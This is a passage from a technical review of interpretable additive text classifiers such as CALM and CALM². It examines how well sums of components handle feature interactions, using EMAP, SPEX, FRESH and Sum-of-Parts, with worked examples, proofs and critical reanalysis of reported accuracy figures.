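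But that sum is a different predictor from the black box. It reproduced only about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs, so it would give users an incomplete account of the predictions. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their scores don't measure considerations such as auditability and the ability to contest a decision.

Adding terms for pairs of features seems to remove much of an additive model's disadvantage. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model in a benchmark of 300 datasets, where it ranked 7th of 32 models on classification and 11th of 29 on regression. Versions without the pairs did worse. The paper also tested the model on unfamiliar data by withholding a whole region of the input space from training on 22 regression datasets. The model's accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading tree-based method, on 18 of them.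 If text models behave similarly, comparisons within one hospital could understate CALM's value at another, but nobody has tested this.

Other measurements are also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues in which interpretable models were somewhat less accurate on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. The comparison is difficult partly because interpretability has no objective measure, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) points out. Atrey and colleagues' scoring system, for instance, gives the number of parameters a weight of 40%. CALM has slightly more parameters than its black-box baseline because it adds a head for each component, so it would count as no more interpretable on that part of the scale.

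Interpretable models can also require more labour instead of losing accuracy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that an interpretable model often matches a black box only after specialists have built their knowledge into it. CALM moves much of this work to a language model, which writes the questions and extracts the answers, although someone still has to check them.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) reports the ethicist Alex John London's conclusion that any trade-off in medicine should favour accuracy, because a less accurate system harms patients. Rudin's manhole project suggests, in reply, that a model people can inspect may help them find errors that a black box would hide. Inspecting CALM revealed that it gave different risk scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. But K and colleagues did not correct the error and retrain the model, or test whether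 doctors make better decisions with CALM than with the more accurate black box.

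## Interactions that a sum of components misses

CALM-Distill recovers much of the lost accuracy while remaining a strict sum, but no training method can make a sum represent an interaction. This limit doesn't reduce accuracy on tasks where the best possible classifier is itself a sum, but on some other tasks no sum does better than guessing.

### When a sum loses nothing

Suppose that the label $y$ is 0 or 1 and that the components are independent given the label. This means that among documents with the same label, the text of one component tells you nothing about the text of another. The probability of the whole document under each label is then the product of the probabilities of its components. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the two labels after seeing the document are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the document's probabilities under the two labels. Taking logarithms turns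 the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_M)}{P(y=0 \mid x_1,\dots,x_M)} = \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid y=1)}{P(x_i \mid y=0)}$$

The first term on the right is a constant, which an additive model can store in its bias. Each of the other terms depends on only one component, so an additive model can give exactly the right log-odds, and no black box could do better with the same text. Naive Bayes assumes this independence.

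For example, suppose that 10% of patients die. The physical exam mentions drowsiness for 40% of those who die and 10% of those who survive, and the medication list includes warfarin for 30% and 15%, respectively. The log-odds of death start at log(1/9) = −2.20. Drowsiness adds log 4 = 1.39 and warfarin adds log 2 = 0.69, giving −0.12, or a 47% risk. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients, the expected number with both findings is 12 of the 100 who die and 13.5 of the 900 who survive, and 12 out of 25.5 is 47%.

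A sum can give the correct log-odds if the components are independent within each class, but independence isn't necessary. The components can depend on each other as long as the dependence is the same in both classes, because it then cancels out of the likelihood ratio. They can even be copies of each other. If a form always repeats the diagnosis in two fields, Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, but a trained additive model can give each field half the weight and still get the log-odds right.

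A sum cannot score every patient correctly when a cancer may be mentioned in either of two sections of a clinical note, or in both, and the second mention adds no information. Suppose one mention raises the log-odds by 1.4 and a second adds nothing. A model that scores each mention at 1.4 then adds 2.8 for a patient with two, while lower scores would underestimate the risk for patients with one. Clinical notes probably contain a lot of this redundancy, because a serious illness affects several sections.

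A black box can also have interactions that the task doesn't require. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* gives an example in which film review classifiers score two pieces of text separately and then joined together. With a linear Naive Bayes model, the log-odds of the joined text equaled the sum of the separate log-odds, but with BERT they did not. The paper attributes this to attention weights, which always sum to one. In a simple one-layer model without position numbers, repeating a word leaves the weighted average and the output unchanged, whereas a sum adds the word's score again with each repetition. Interactions in a black box are therefore not enough to show that a sum would be less accurate.

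### When no sum can work

An insurance claim might have two components: the driver's statement of which door another car hit, left or right, and the garage's report of which door it replaced. The insurer wants to flag claims in which the two disagree. That rule is an exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Suppose that an additive model flags a claim when $b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ is positive. Writing L for left and R for right, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

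$$\begin{aligned} b + f_1(L) + f_2(L) &< 0 \\ b + f_1(R) + f_2(R) &< 0 \\ b + f_1(L) + f_2(R) &> 0 \\ b + f_1(R) + f_2(L) &> 0 \end{aligned}$$

Adding the first two inequalities shows that $2b + f_1(L) + f_1(R) + f_2(L) + f_2(R)$ is negative. Adding the last two shows that the same quantity is positive, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes nothing about $f_1$ and $f_2$, so a larger backbone doesn't help. A sum can get at most three of the four cases right. If all four are equally common, each component alone carries no information about the label, and the sum with the lowest cross-entropy gives every claim a probability of 50%.

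A sum can classify claims correctly when the label requires two conditions together. Suppose the insurer wants to flag claims where the policy started last week, according to the application form, and the car was destroyed, according to the damage report. If each condition adds 1 to a bias of −1.5, the total is −1.5 with neither condition, −0.5 with one and +0.5 with both. Only claims that meet both conditions have a positive total, so the model flags only those.

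But the probabilities may still be wrong. A destroyed car adds 1 to the log-odds whether the policy is a week or ten years old, when in reality it may be suspicious only for a new policy. If $z_{11}$ is the log-odds with both conditions, $z_{10}$ and $z_{01}$ with one, and $z_{00}$ with neither, every sum satisfies

$$z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00} = 0$$

For any other model, the value of the left-hand side measures the interaction between the two conditions.

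Hessel and Lee (2020) point out in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that a sum can represent 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite, which is true when the inputs agree. But a component usually contains more than one fact. When Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical functions of two components with three yes-or-no facts each, they found none that a sum over the two components could reproduce. Real labels are not random functions, though, and medical risk usually rises with each additional sign of illness.

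If developers know about an interaction in advance, they can move it inside a component. For the insurance claims, an extracting model could answer "Do the statement and the garage's report name the same door?", and the additive model would only have to score the answer. Developers need some way to measure the interactions that nobody anticipated.

### Projecting a black box onto a sum

Comparing CALM with a black box measures interactions only indirectly. Hessel and Lee note that a more expressive model can beat an additive one for other reasons, such as a better hyperparameter search or a lucky random seed. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), instead removes the interactions from a single trained model.

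They developed EMAP for models that classify an image together with a text. Take $N$ test examples, each with a text $t_i$ and an image $v_i$, and run the model on all $N^2$ combinations, including texts paired with the wrong images. If $f(t_i, v_j)$ is the logit for text $i$ with image $j$, the projection is

$$\hat f(t_i, v_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f(t_i, v_k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f(t_k, v_j) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k,l} f(t_k, v_l)$$

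The first term is the average logit for text $i$ across all images, and the second is the average for image $j$ across all texts. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. The result is a score for the text plus a score for the image.

No other sum has a lower squared error against the model over the $N^2$ combinations. The logits form a table with one row per text and one column per image. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each row's score is zero, so the errors in that row add up to zero, and the same is true for each column. The formula satisfies both conditions.

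Hessel and Lee give an example with three texts and three images. The real pairs are on the diagonal:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The projection is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8 for the first real pair, and 2.1 and 0.5 for the other two. The model's probabilities for the three pairs were 21%, 95% and 67%. The projection changes them to 31%, 89% and 62%, so the predicted classes don't change.

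Comparing a model's accuracy before and after the projection shows how much it relies on interactions. Hessel and Lee first tried tasks that require interactions by design. On a synthetic task, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% after projection, close to guessing. They also projected LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. On two datasets whose designers had made it hard to answer from the question or the picture alone, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%.

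By contrast, the projection had almost no effect on the best model's score on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On the seventh, classifying how a tweet's text and image relate, F1 fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

The accuracy gap between two models can overstate the benefit of combining text with images. On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model on text and image features had an accuracy of 76.1%, and a more flexible model had 80.9%. The flexible model's additive projection still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from scoring the text and the image better separately.

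EMAP measures what a model has learned, which may be less than could be learned from the task. Hessel and Lee suggest that learning interactions may require more data than these tasks provide, and the smallest dataset had about 600 posts.

### Applying the projection to text components

Hessel and Lee suggest using EMAP for two groups of features within a text, such as the two sentences in a task that asks whether one follows from the other. The insurance claims are similar. Suppose a black box flags a claim with 90% probability when the policy is new and the car is destroyed, and with 10% probability otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, the projection gives 75% when both conditions hold, 25% when one does and 4% when neither does, so it still puts every claim in the same class as the black box. If the black box instead flags a claim with 90% probability when the two accounts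 name different doors and 10% when they agree, the projection gives 50% in every case.

With $M$ components, the projection becomes

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bar f_i(x_i) - (M-1)\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\bar f_i(x_i)$ is the average logit when component $i$ is fixed and the others vary over all combinations. For 100 notes with eight sections, there are $100^8 = 10^{16}$ combinations, so one has to estimate the averages from random samples.

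A test that needs fewer runs treats each note as two parts, one section and everything else. With 500 notes, this takes 250,000 runs per section, or about two million for all eight. It shows whether the allergies section, for instance, interacts with the rest of the note, but not which other section is involved.

Swapping sections between patients creates some impossible notes, such as a pregnant woman with a history of prostate cancer. The projection gives these notes the same weight as real ones, even though the model was not trained on anything like them. A large drop in accuracy could therefore partly reflect how the model behaves on impossible notes. An additive model like CALM trains only on real notes and might fit them better than the projection does, so the projection's accuracy is not an upper limit for CALM. A small drop is easier to interpret because it shows that a sum can classify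 the real notes almost as well. K and colleagues did not run this test on their black boxes.

### Masking the words of a single document

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures interactions between much smaller pieces of text. It explains one prediction at a time by masking parts of the document, as LIME does, but fits a function that includes interactions.

Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves "fails to impress", which turns the prediction from positive to negative. Here are some invented logits for the positive class:

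| Words kept | Logit | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +3 | +1 |
| Only "never" | −2 | 0 |
| Only "fails" | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | +1 | −1 |

The double negative "never fails" behaves like the opposite of exclusive-or, since the sentence is positive when both words are present or both are absent. In the closest sum, each word raises the logit by 1, so both look like words of praise. Kang and colleagues report the same result for methods that score each word separately. The sum also wrongly predicts that the sentence with neither word is negative.

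To include interactions, let $s_i$ be +1 if the model sees word $i$ and −1 if the word is masked. Any function of the masks can then be written as

$$f(s) = \sum_{T} c_T \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of words. In the example, $f = 0.5\,s_1 + 0.5\,s_2 + 2\,s_1 s_2$, so the coefficient for the pair is four times as large as the one for either word. A sum keeps only the constant and the terms for single words.

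A document with $n$ words has $2^n$ of these coefficients, far too many to estimate individually. SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into groups, and the outputs give only each group's total. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one that matters. Repeating the measurement with shifted masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which words it involves. SPEX identifies the words from this pattern using an error-correcting code, the kind of technique used to recover messages from noisy transmissions. It then subtracts the coefficient and looks for the next one.

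The assumption that few interactions matter has some independent support. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted the interactions in several language models for 20 inputs and found that only a few were large.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses another regularity, which is that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets within it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such functions, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on masked text and calculates the coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the model's behaviour on a film review of several hundred words.

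Both papers measure how well the fitted function $\hat f$ predicts the model's output for new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f - \hat f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average output $\bar f$ scores 0. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful by this measure than additive fits. Kang and colleagues' results for SPEX show how the gap varies with the task and the length of the text:

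| Text and components | Sum | Sum with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Questions about articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Questions about articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

For short reviews, adding pairs of sentences closes most of the gap. The questions in the last two rows require facts from several sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, pairs close only about half of the gap, and the rest comes from interactions among three or more sentences.

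*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which, like ProxySPEX, fits trees, but can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Its estimates had lower error than those of ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction works best for pairs in small problems, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 components, which would include clinical notes with 8 or 22 sections.

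### Why the two findings are compatible

EMAP often finds that removing interactions lowers accuracy by almost nothing, while SPEX finds that a sum misses a large part of a model's behaviour. The choice of tasks partly explains this difference. EMAP also finds large drops in accuracy when questions require both the text and the picture, and SPEX finds the largest gaps between the sum and the model when an answer requires several sentences.

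The components also differ in size. In Hessel and Lee's tests, the entire text is one component, so the projection preserves interactions between its words, such as "never" and "fails". In SPEX, each word or sentence is a separate component. CALM's sections are closer to Hessel and Lee's components, since "never fails to impress" would fall within a single section.

$R^2$ and accuracy can lead to different conclusions even with the same task and components. $R^2$ penalizes every error in the logit, but accuracy changes only if the predicted class does. In Hessel and Lee's table of nine logits, the projection has an $R^2$ of only 0.66 over all nine combinations, about the same as a sum of word scores for a medium-length film review. Yet it predicts the same class as the model for all three real pairs.

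SPEX and EMAP also use different inputs. SPEX measures the model's output on documents with about half the words masked, so some of the interactions it finds may matter only for masked text. EMAP runs the model on artificial combinations too, but Hessel and Lee calculate the final accuracy on real pairs.

The relevant evidence for CALM is therefore its loss of accuracy on real notes, which K and colleagues attribute to the missing interactions between sections. They designed an extension to add these interactions back.

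### Adding pairs of components to CALM

CALM², an extension of CALM, adds a term for every pair of components. K and colleagues give the example of a lab result that looks normal on its own but is worrying given the patient's age. If the result and the age are in different sections, CALM has to score each without the other.

The most direct solution would be to run the backbone on the text of every pair. With eight sections there are 28 pairs, and each section appears in seven of them, so the backbone would have to process eight times as many tokens as CALM does. With 50 components, it would process 50 times as many. CALM² instead reuses the vector $h_i$ that the backbone has already calculated for each component:

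$$\ell_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\bigl(U_i h_i \odot U_j h_j\bigr)$$

The matrix $U_i$ reduces the vector for component $i$, which may have thousands of coordinates, to $R$ numbers, where $R$ is 8 or 16. $U_j$ does the same for component $j$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The pair's own head $W_{ij}$ turns the $R$ products into one logit per class.

The multiplication allows CALM² to represent interactions. For the two accounts of the damaged door, if $R$ is 1 and the projections give +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", the product is +1 when the accounts agree and −1 when they differ. A head that multiplies this product by −1 then solves the exclusive-or problem, which no sum of components can solve.

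This is still more limited than running the backbone on both texts together, because the backbone summarizes each component in a vector without seeing the other. If a detail in the medical history matters only because of something in the present illness, it has to be kept in the summary and then in the 8 or 16 numbers.

CALM² combines the single and pair terms as

$$z = \frac{1-\beta}{M}\sum_{i} \ell_i + \frac{\beta}{\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \ell_{ij}$$

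K and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a prior belief about how much to rely on interactions. With eight sections and $\beta = 0.5$, each section's logits have a weight of 0.063 and each pair's a weight of 0.018. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.113 and 0.004. The heads can learn larger logits to compensate for a small weight, so $\beta$ doesn't fix the share of the score that comes from pairs. Its main effect is that a smaller value makes the pair terms learn more slowly during training.

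### How many pairs can a person read?

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components:

| Data | Components | Pairs | Total terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Discharge notes | 22 | 231 | 253 |
| Questions and answers | 50 | 1,225 | 1,275 |

With eight sections, each patient has 28 pair contributions, which fit in a small triangular chart that a doctor could look over. A chart with 231 cells might still help a developer search for errors. Nobody will check 1,225 numbers for each patient, even though each number is an exact part of the calculation.

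An explanation could show only the largest terms, and the findings on sparsity suggest that a few pairs may account for most of the effect. But the omitted terms still contribute to the score, and a thousand small ones can have a large combined effect. Pair terms also make the single terms harder to interpret, because a pair term can absorb part of the effect of either component alone.

Understanding how the model treats a pair in general is harder still. K and colleagues propose heat maps that show $\ell_{ij}$ for different values of the two components. Even with only five typical answers to each question, one pair needs 25 cells, and 1,225 pairs need more than 30,000. They call CALM² fully interpretable, but all their example explanations come from models without pairs.

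The work on SPEX raises similar doubts. Kang and colleagues warn that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to understand than single effects. Kang and colleagues also found that SPEX's interactions overlapped with the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions what this overlap implies for human understanding, because the annotators marked a flat set of items, while SPEX returns logical combinations of them.

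### Does CALM² outperform CALM?

K and colleagues tested CALM² on the admission notes with five backbones and four combinations of $R$ and $\beta$. They conclude that it outperforms CALM and narrows the gap to black-box fine-tuning. These are the AUC-PR scores:

| Backbone | CALM | $\beta=0.1$, $R=8$ | $\beta=0.1$, $R=16$ | $\beta=0.5$, $R=8$ | $\beta=0.5$, $R=16$ | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
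| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.503 | 0.532 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.482 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.462 | 0.476 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.481 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.503 |

CALM² beats CALM in only 10 of the 20 comparisons. It wins all four with Gemma 3 and none with Phi-3.5-mini. Its average score is 0.476, practically the same as CALM's 0.475. Its results on the other measures are only slightly better, with a higher AUC-ROC in 11 comparisons and a higher F1 in 12.

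Luck could explain nearly all of the gain from taking the best of the four settings for each backbone. These best scores average 0.487, which would close about 40% of the gap to whole-text fine-tuning. But a developer can't choose a setting by its score on the test patients, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be high by luck. The four scores for a backbone have a standard deviation of about 0.009 on average. If all four settings were equally good, the best would typically beat their average by about one standard deviation, and the actual difference is 0.011.

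The proper method is to choose $R$ and $\beta$ on the validation patients and report the test score of that choice alone. K and colleagues say that they select models on validation data, but they print test scores for all four settings without saying which one the validation data favoured. Even this method might not find the best setting, because with 514 deaths among the validation patients, an AUC-PR near 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.022, although comparing models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

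Using one setting for every backbone would avoid the problem, but no setting is consistently good. The setting with the highest average, 0.480, is $R=16$ and $\beta=0.5$, which is the best for the smallest Qwen3 but the worst for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. This setting's average gain over CALM is 0.004, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Interactions between sections may still matter despite these results. The pair terms learn from about 7,000 patients and work from compressed summaries. A model that ran the backbone on pairs of sections might do better. On tabular data, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that pair terms clearly helped, perhaps because each component was a single value. A section of a note contains many facts, and CALM can represent interactions among them without pair terms.

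The results for CALM-Distill also suggest that missing interactions explain only part of CALM's loss in accuracy. At its best setting, distillation recovered about two-thirds of the loss in AUC-PR without any pair terms, so most of the loss came from ordinary training failing to find a better strict sum. K and colleagues did not try distilling the black box into CALM², which would show whether pair terms help when the model has a better training signal.

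## Sums whose weights depend on the whole text

CALM² represents interactions by adding a term for every pair of sections. Another approach keeps the list of terms short but lets the rest of the document change how much each one counts. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such models self-attributing neural networks and define them as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i \, h(x_{G_i})$$

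Here $G_i$ is a group of words, $x_{G_i}$ is the text with all other words masked, and $h$ scores what remains. The weight $\theta(x)_i$ can depend on the whole text. A group's contribution is its weight times its score, $\alpha_i = \theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i})$, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. CALM is a special case in which the groups are the sections and every weight is $1/M$.

If the weights can be any function of the text, this form doesn't restrict the classifier. Any black box $F$ can be written this way by making one arbitrary word the only group, having $h$ return 1 for it, and setting its weight to $F(x)$. The explanation then attributes the whole prediction to that word. The value of such an explanation therefore depends on how a design limits its weights and groups.

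### Two words that count only together

You and colleagues argue that groups need to contain several words, because contributions from single words cannot describe an interaction. Their argument uses a quantity called insertion error. Start with an empty text, insert a subset $S$ of the document's words, and compare the change in the true function $f^*$ with the contributions of all groups that lie entirely within $S$:

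$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\, f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

The total insertion error adds this up over every possible subset.

The simplest example has two words and $f^* = x_1 x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a text that contains both words, with one contribution per word, the errors are:

| Words inserted | True value | Sum of contributions | Error |
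|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | $\alpha_1$ | $\lvert\alpha_1\rvert$ |
| Second only | 0 | $\alpha_2$ | $\lvert\alpha_2\rvert$ |
| Both | 1 | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ | $\lvert 1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2\rvert$ |

The three quantities $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ always add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1, and no choice of contributions can bring the total error below 1. A single group containing both words, with a contribution of 1, has no error, because it adds 1 when both words are present and nothing when only one is.

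A product of more than two words causes no more total error than a product of two. Giving every word a contribution of zero is wrong only for the complete text, so the total error is 1 however many words there are. The error grows when products overlap. The main theorem of You and colleagues divides the words into three equal sets and uses a function that gains 1 if all the words in the first and second sets are present, and another 1 if all those in the second and third sets are. They calculated the lower bound on the error for up to 20 words and found roughly exponential growth. Using two groups of words, one for each product, removes the error completely, and a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups.

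### What the bound implies for accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues conclude that networks with one word per group cannot perform well on such functions. But they base this on insertion error, which measures how well the contributions for one document predict the true score of masked copies of it. It doesn't measure mistakes on test documents.

In the two-word example, suppose each word contributes 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The definition allows this because weights can depend on the whole text. The output then equals $x_1 x_2$ for every text, so the network makes no mistakes. Its total insertion error is still 1, because the calculation keeps both contributions at 0.5 while removing words.

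Even a sum with fixed weights can classify every text here correctly, just as it could flag the insurance claims that combined a new policy with a destroyed car.

The exponential growth is also less serious than it seems, because the number of subsets doubles with each added word. Suppose a document has 18 words in three sets of six, and every word is given a contribution of zero. The total insertion error is 128, but there are 262,144 subsets, so the average is below 0.0005. The true value is zero for nearly all subsets. But for the complete document, which is what a classifier would receive, the true value is 2 and the contributions sum to 0.

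The results of You et al. on deletion error, which is measured by removing words from the full text, are more substantial. For a product of 20 words, their fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets, an average of 0.18. Deleting any one word lowers the true value from 1 to 0, which seems to call for a contribution of 1 from each word, but deleting two words also lowers the value by only 1.

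They describe the words in these products as correlated, but the theorem depends on whether the words interact in $f^*$, not on how often they occur together. For example, two form fields that always repeat each other are perfectly correlated, yet a sum can handle them. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust single-word contributions as predictions about edited text, but only experiments can show how grouping affects accuracy.

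### Classifying from one excerpt

The simplest design with text-dependent groups has a single group with a weight of 1. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced a method of this type called FRESH, which has three steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on whole texts, then use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each token.
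2. Keep either the highest-scoring tokens or the continuous passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a second BERT on these excerpts alone, and use it to make the predictions.

The second model in FRESH receives only the excerpt, so no other words can enter its calculation. This guarantee holds even if the importance scores explain the first model poorly.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with BERT on full texts, using macro-F1:

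| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Share kept | Full text | Best excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Complete film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

MultiRC is a reading test in which the classifier gets a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. FRESH takes its excerpts only from the passage.

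The loss is largest for single sentences, where 20% of the text is about three tokens. Reviewers repeat their verdict in long reviews, so a short excerpt can be enough. The excerpt scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of four variants on the test data. Accuracy also depends on the method for scoring importance. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided* (2023) reports that FRESH scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews with the post-hoc method DeepLift, against 96.9 for the full text, but scored lower with some other methods.

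Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 texts from each of two datasets using only the excerpts. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's continuous excerpts, 65% with random ones, and 87% with the evidence human annotators had marked. So FRESH's excerpts often seem to lack the evidence a person would need, even though the second BERT did almost as well with them as with the full passage.

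An excerpt also gives less information than a list of contributions, because it shows which words the second model could have used but not which of them favoured the answer or by how much. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot readily say why FRESH selected a particular excerpt. The selection depends on how the first model processes the whole text, and that process remains a black box.

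### Learning several groups and their weights

Sum-of-Parts, You and colleagues' own model, classifies up to 20 overlapping excerpts and takes a weighted average of the results. It has three parts:

- The group generator processes the full text with a copy of most of the backbone, then uses attention to score the tokens once for each group. Each group keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores.
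- The backbone, a BERT model already fine-tuned on the task, scores the text of each group with all other tokens masked. Its weights stay frozen.
- The group selector compares the backbone's vectors for the groups and gives each group a weight.

Training adjusts the generator and selector together, using only the document labels. The masks are binary, because even a small weight on a token outside the group would let that token's content reach the backbone.

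The selector calculates a number for each group and converts these numbers into weights with a function called sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every number, chosen so that the weights sum to 1, and sets negative results to zero. For three groups with the numbers 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.5 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Many groups get a weight of exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short.

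Suppose these groups come from a passage in MultiRC, and that positive scores favour "correct". Someone then edits a sentence that belongs only to the third group. The edit raises that group's selector number from −0.5 to 1.1 but happens to leave its score unchanged. If the generator still chooses the same groups, the result is:

| Group | Score | Weight before | Contribution before | Weight after | Contribution after |
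|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 0.7 | +1.4 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Sum | | | +1.1 | | +0.1 |

The probability of "correct" falls from 75% to 52%. Group 1 now contributes 1.0 instead of 1.4, although its words and score are the same. Before the edit, group 3's low selector number left all the weight to the other two groups. Its own contribution was zero, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that its text didn't matter.

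The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the output must lie between the lowest and highest group scores. This prevents the model from putting the whole prediction into a weight. The limit is still loose, because if some groups favour "correct" and others "incorrect", the weights can produce either answer.

### Accuracy on MultiRC

You and colleagues report these error rates on MultiRC:

| Method | Error rate |
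|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.366 |
| One excerpt, selected with RISE | 0.366 |
| One excerpt, selected as in FRESH | 0.386 |

Sum-of-Parts makes about five more mistakes per 100 answers than BERT. It makes two fewer per 100 than FRESH, a difference within the reported margins of error (±0.021 for Sum-of-Parts and ±0.039 for FRESH). RISE, a post-hoc method that masks random parts of the input, does equally well with one excerpt. On this dataset, learning many groups and their weights brought no clear benefit over choosing a single excerpt well. The groups also overlapped no more with the evidence people had marked than FRESH's excerpts did.

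Another problem with the comparison with FRESH is that You et al. kept the backbone frozen for every method, so their version of FRESH gives excerpts to a BERT model trained on complete passages. Jain et al. retrained BERT on the excerpts and lost only 0.01 in macro-F1 on the same dataset. Retraining might help Sum-of-Parts too, since its backbone has to classify passages with 80% of their tokens missing.

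The evidence for learned groups is stronger for images. On ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object in a photograph, the error rate was 26.7% for Sum-of-Parts and 53.7% for FRESH, compared with 9.7% for the backbone on complete images. Performance stopped improving at about five groups, so a developer may not need to run the backbone 20 times for each input.

### Can the choice of groups reveal the answer?

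The generator in Sum-of-Parts processes the full text before choosing groups, so, like other classifiers that select words first, it could determine the answer by which words it chooses. If a passage says that a man did not sell his house, a group that leaves out "not" supports the opposite answer. The Sum-of-Parts paper acknowledges that the model's explanations are uninformative if the groups already encode the label.

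To test for this leakage, You and colleagues trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the masks alone, which show the positions the generator selected but not their content. They ran this test only on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, scored 0.10% on the masks from Sum-of-Parts, compared with 2.55% for FRESH and 13.40% for the worst method. They conclude that the groups in Sum-of-Parts do not leak the label.

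However, a simple linear probe scored 2.62% on the masks from Sum-of-Parts, about 26 times the rate for guessing. You et al. set this result aside because the linear probe scored about as high for most of the other methods. But the result shows that the masks contain some information about the label that the convolutional network failed to find. Some of this information may be harmless, since a mask that follows the outline of a giraffe reveals the class by covering the right object.

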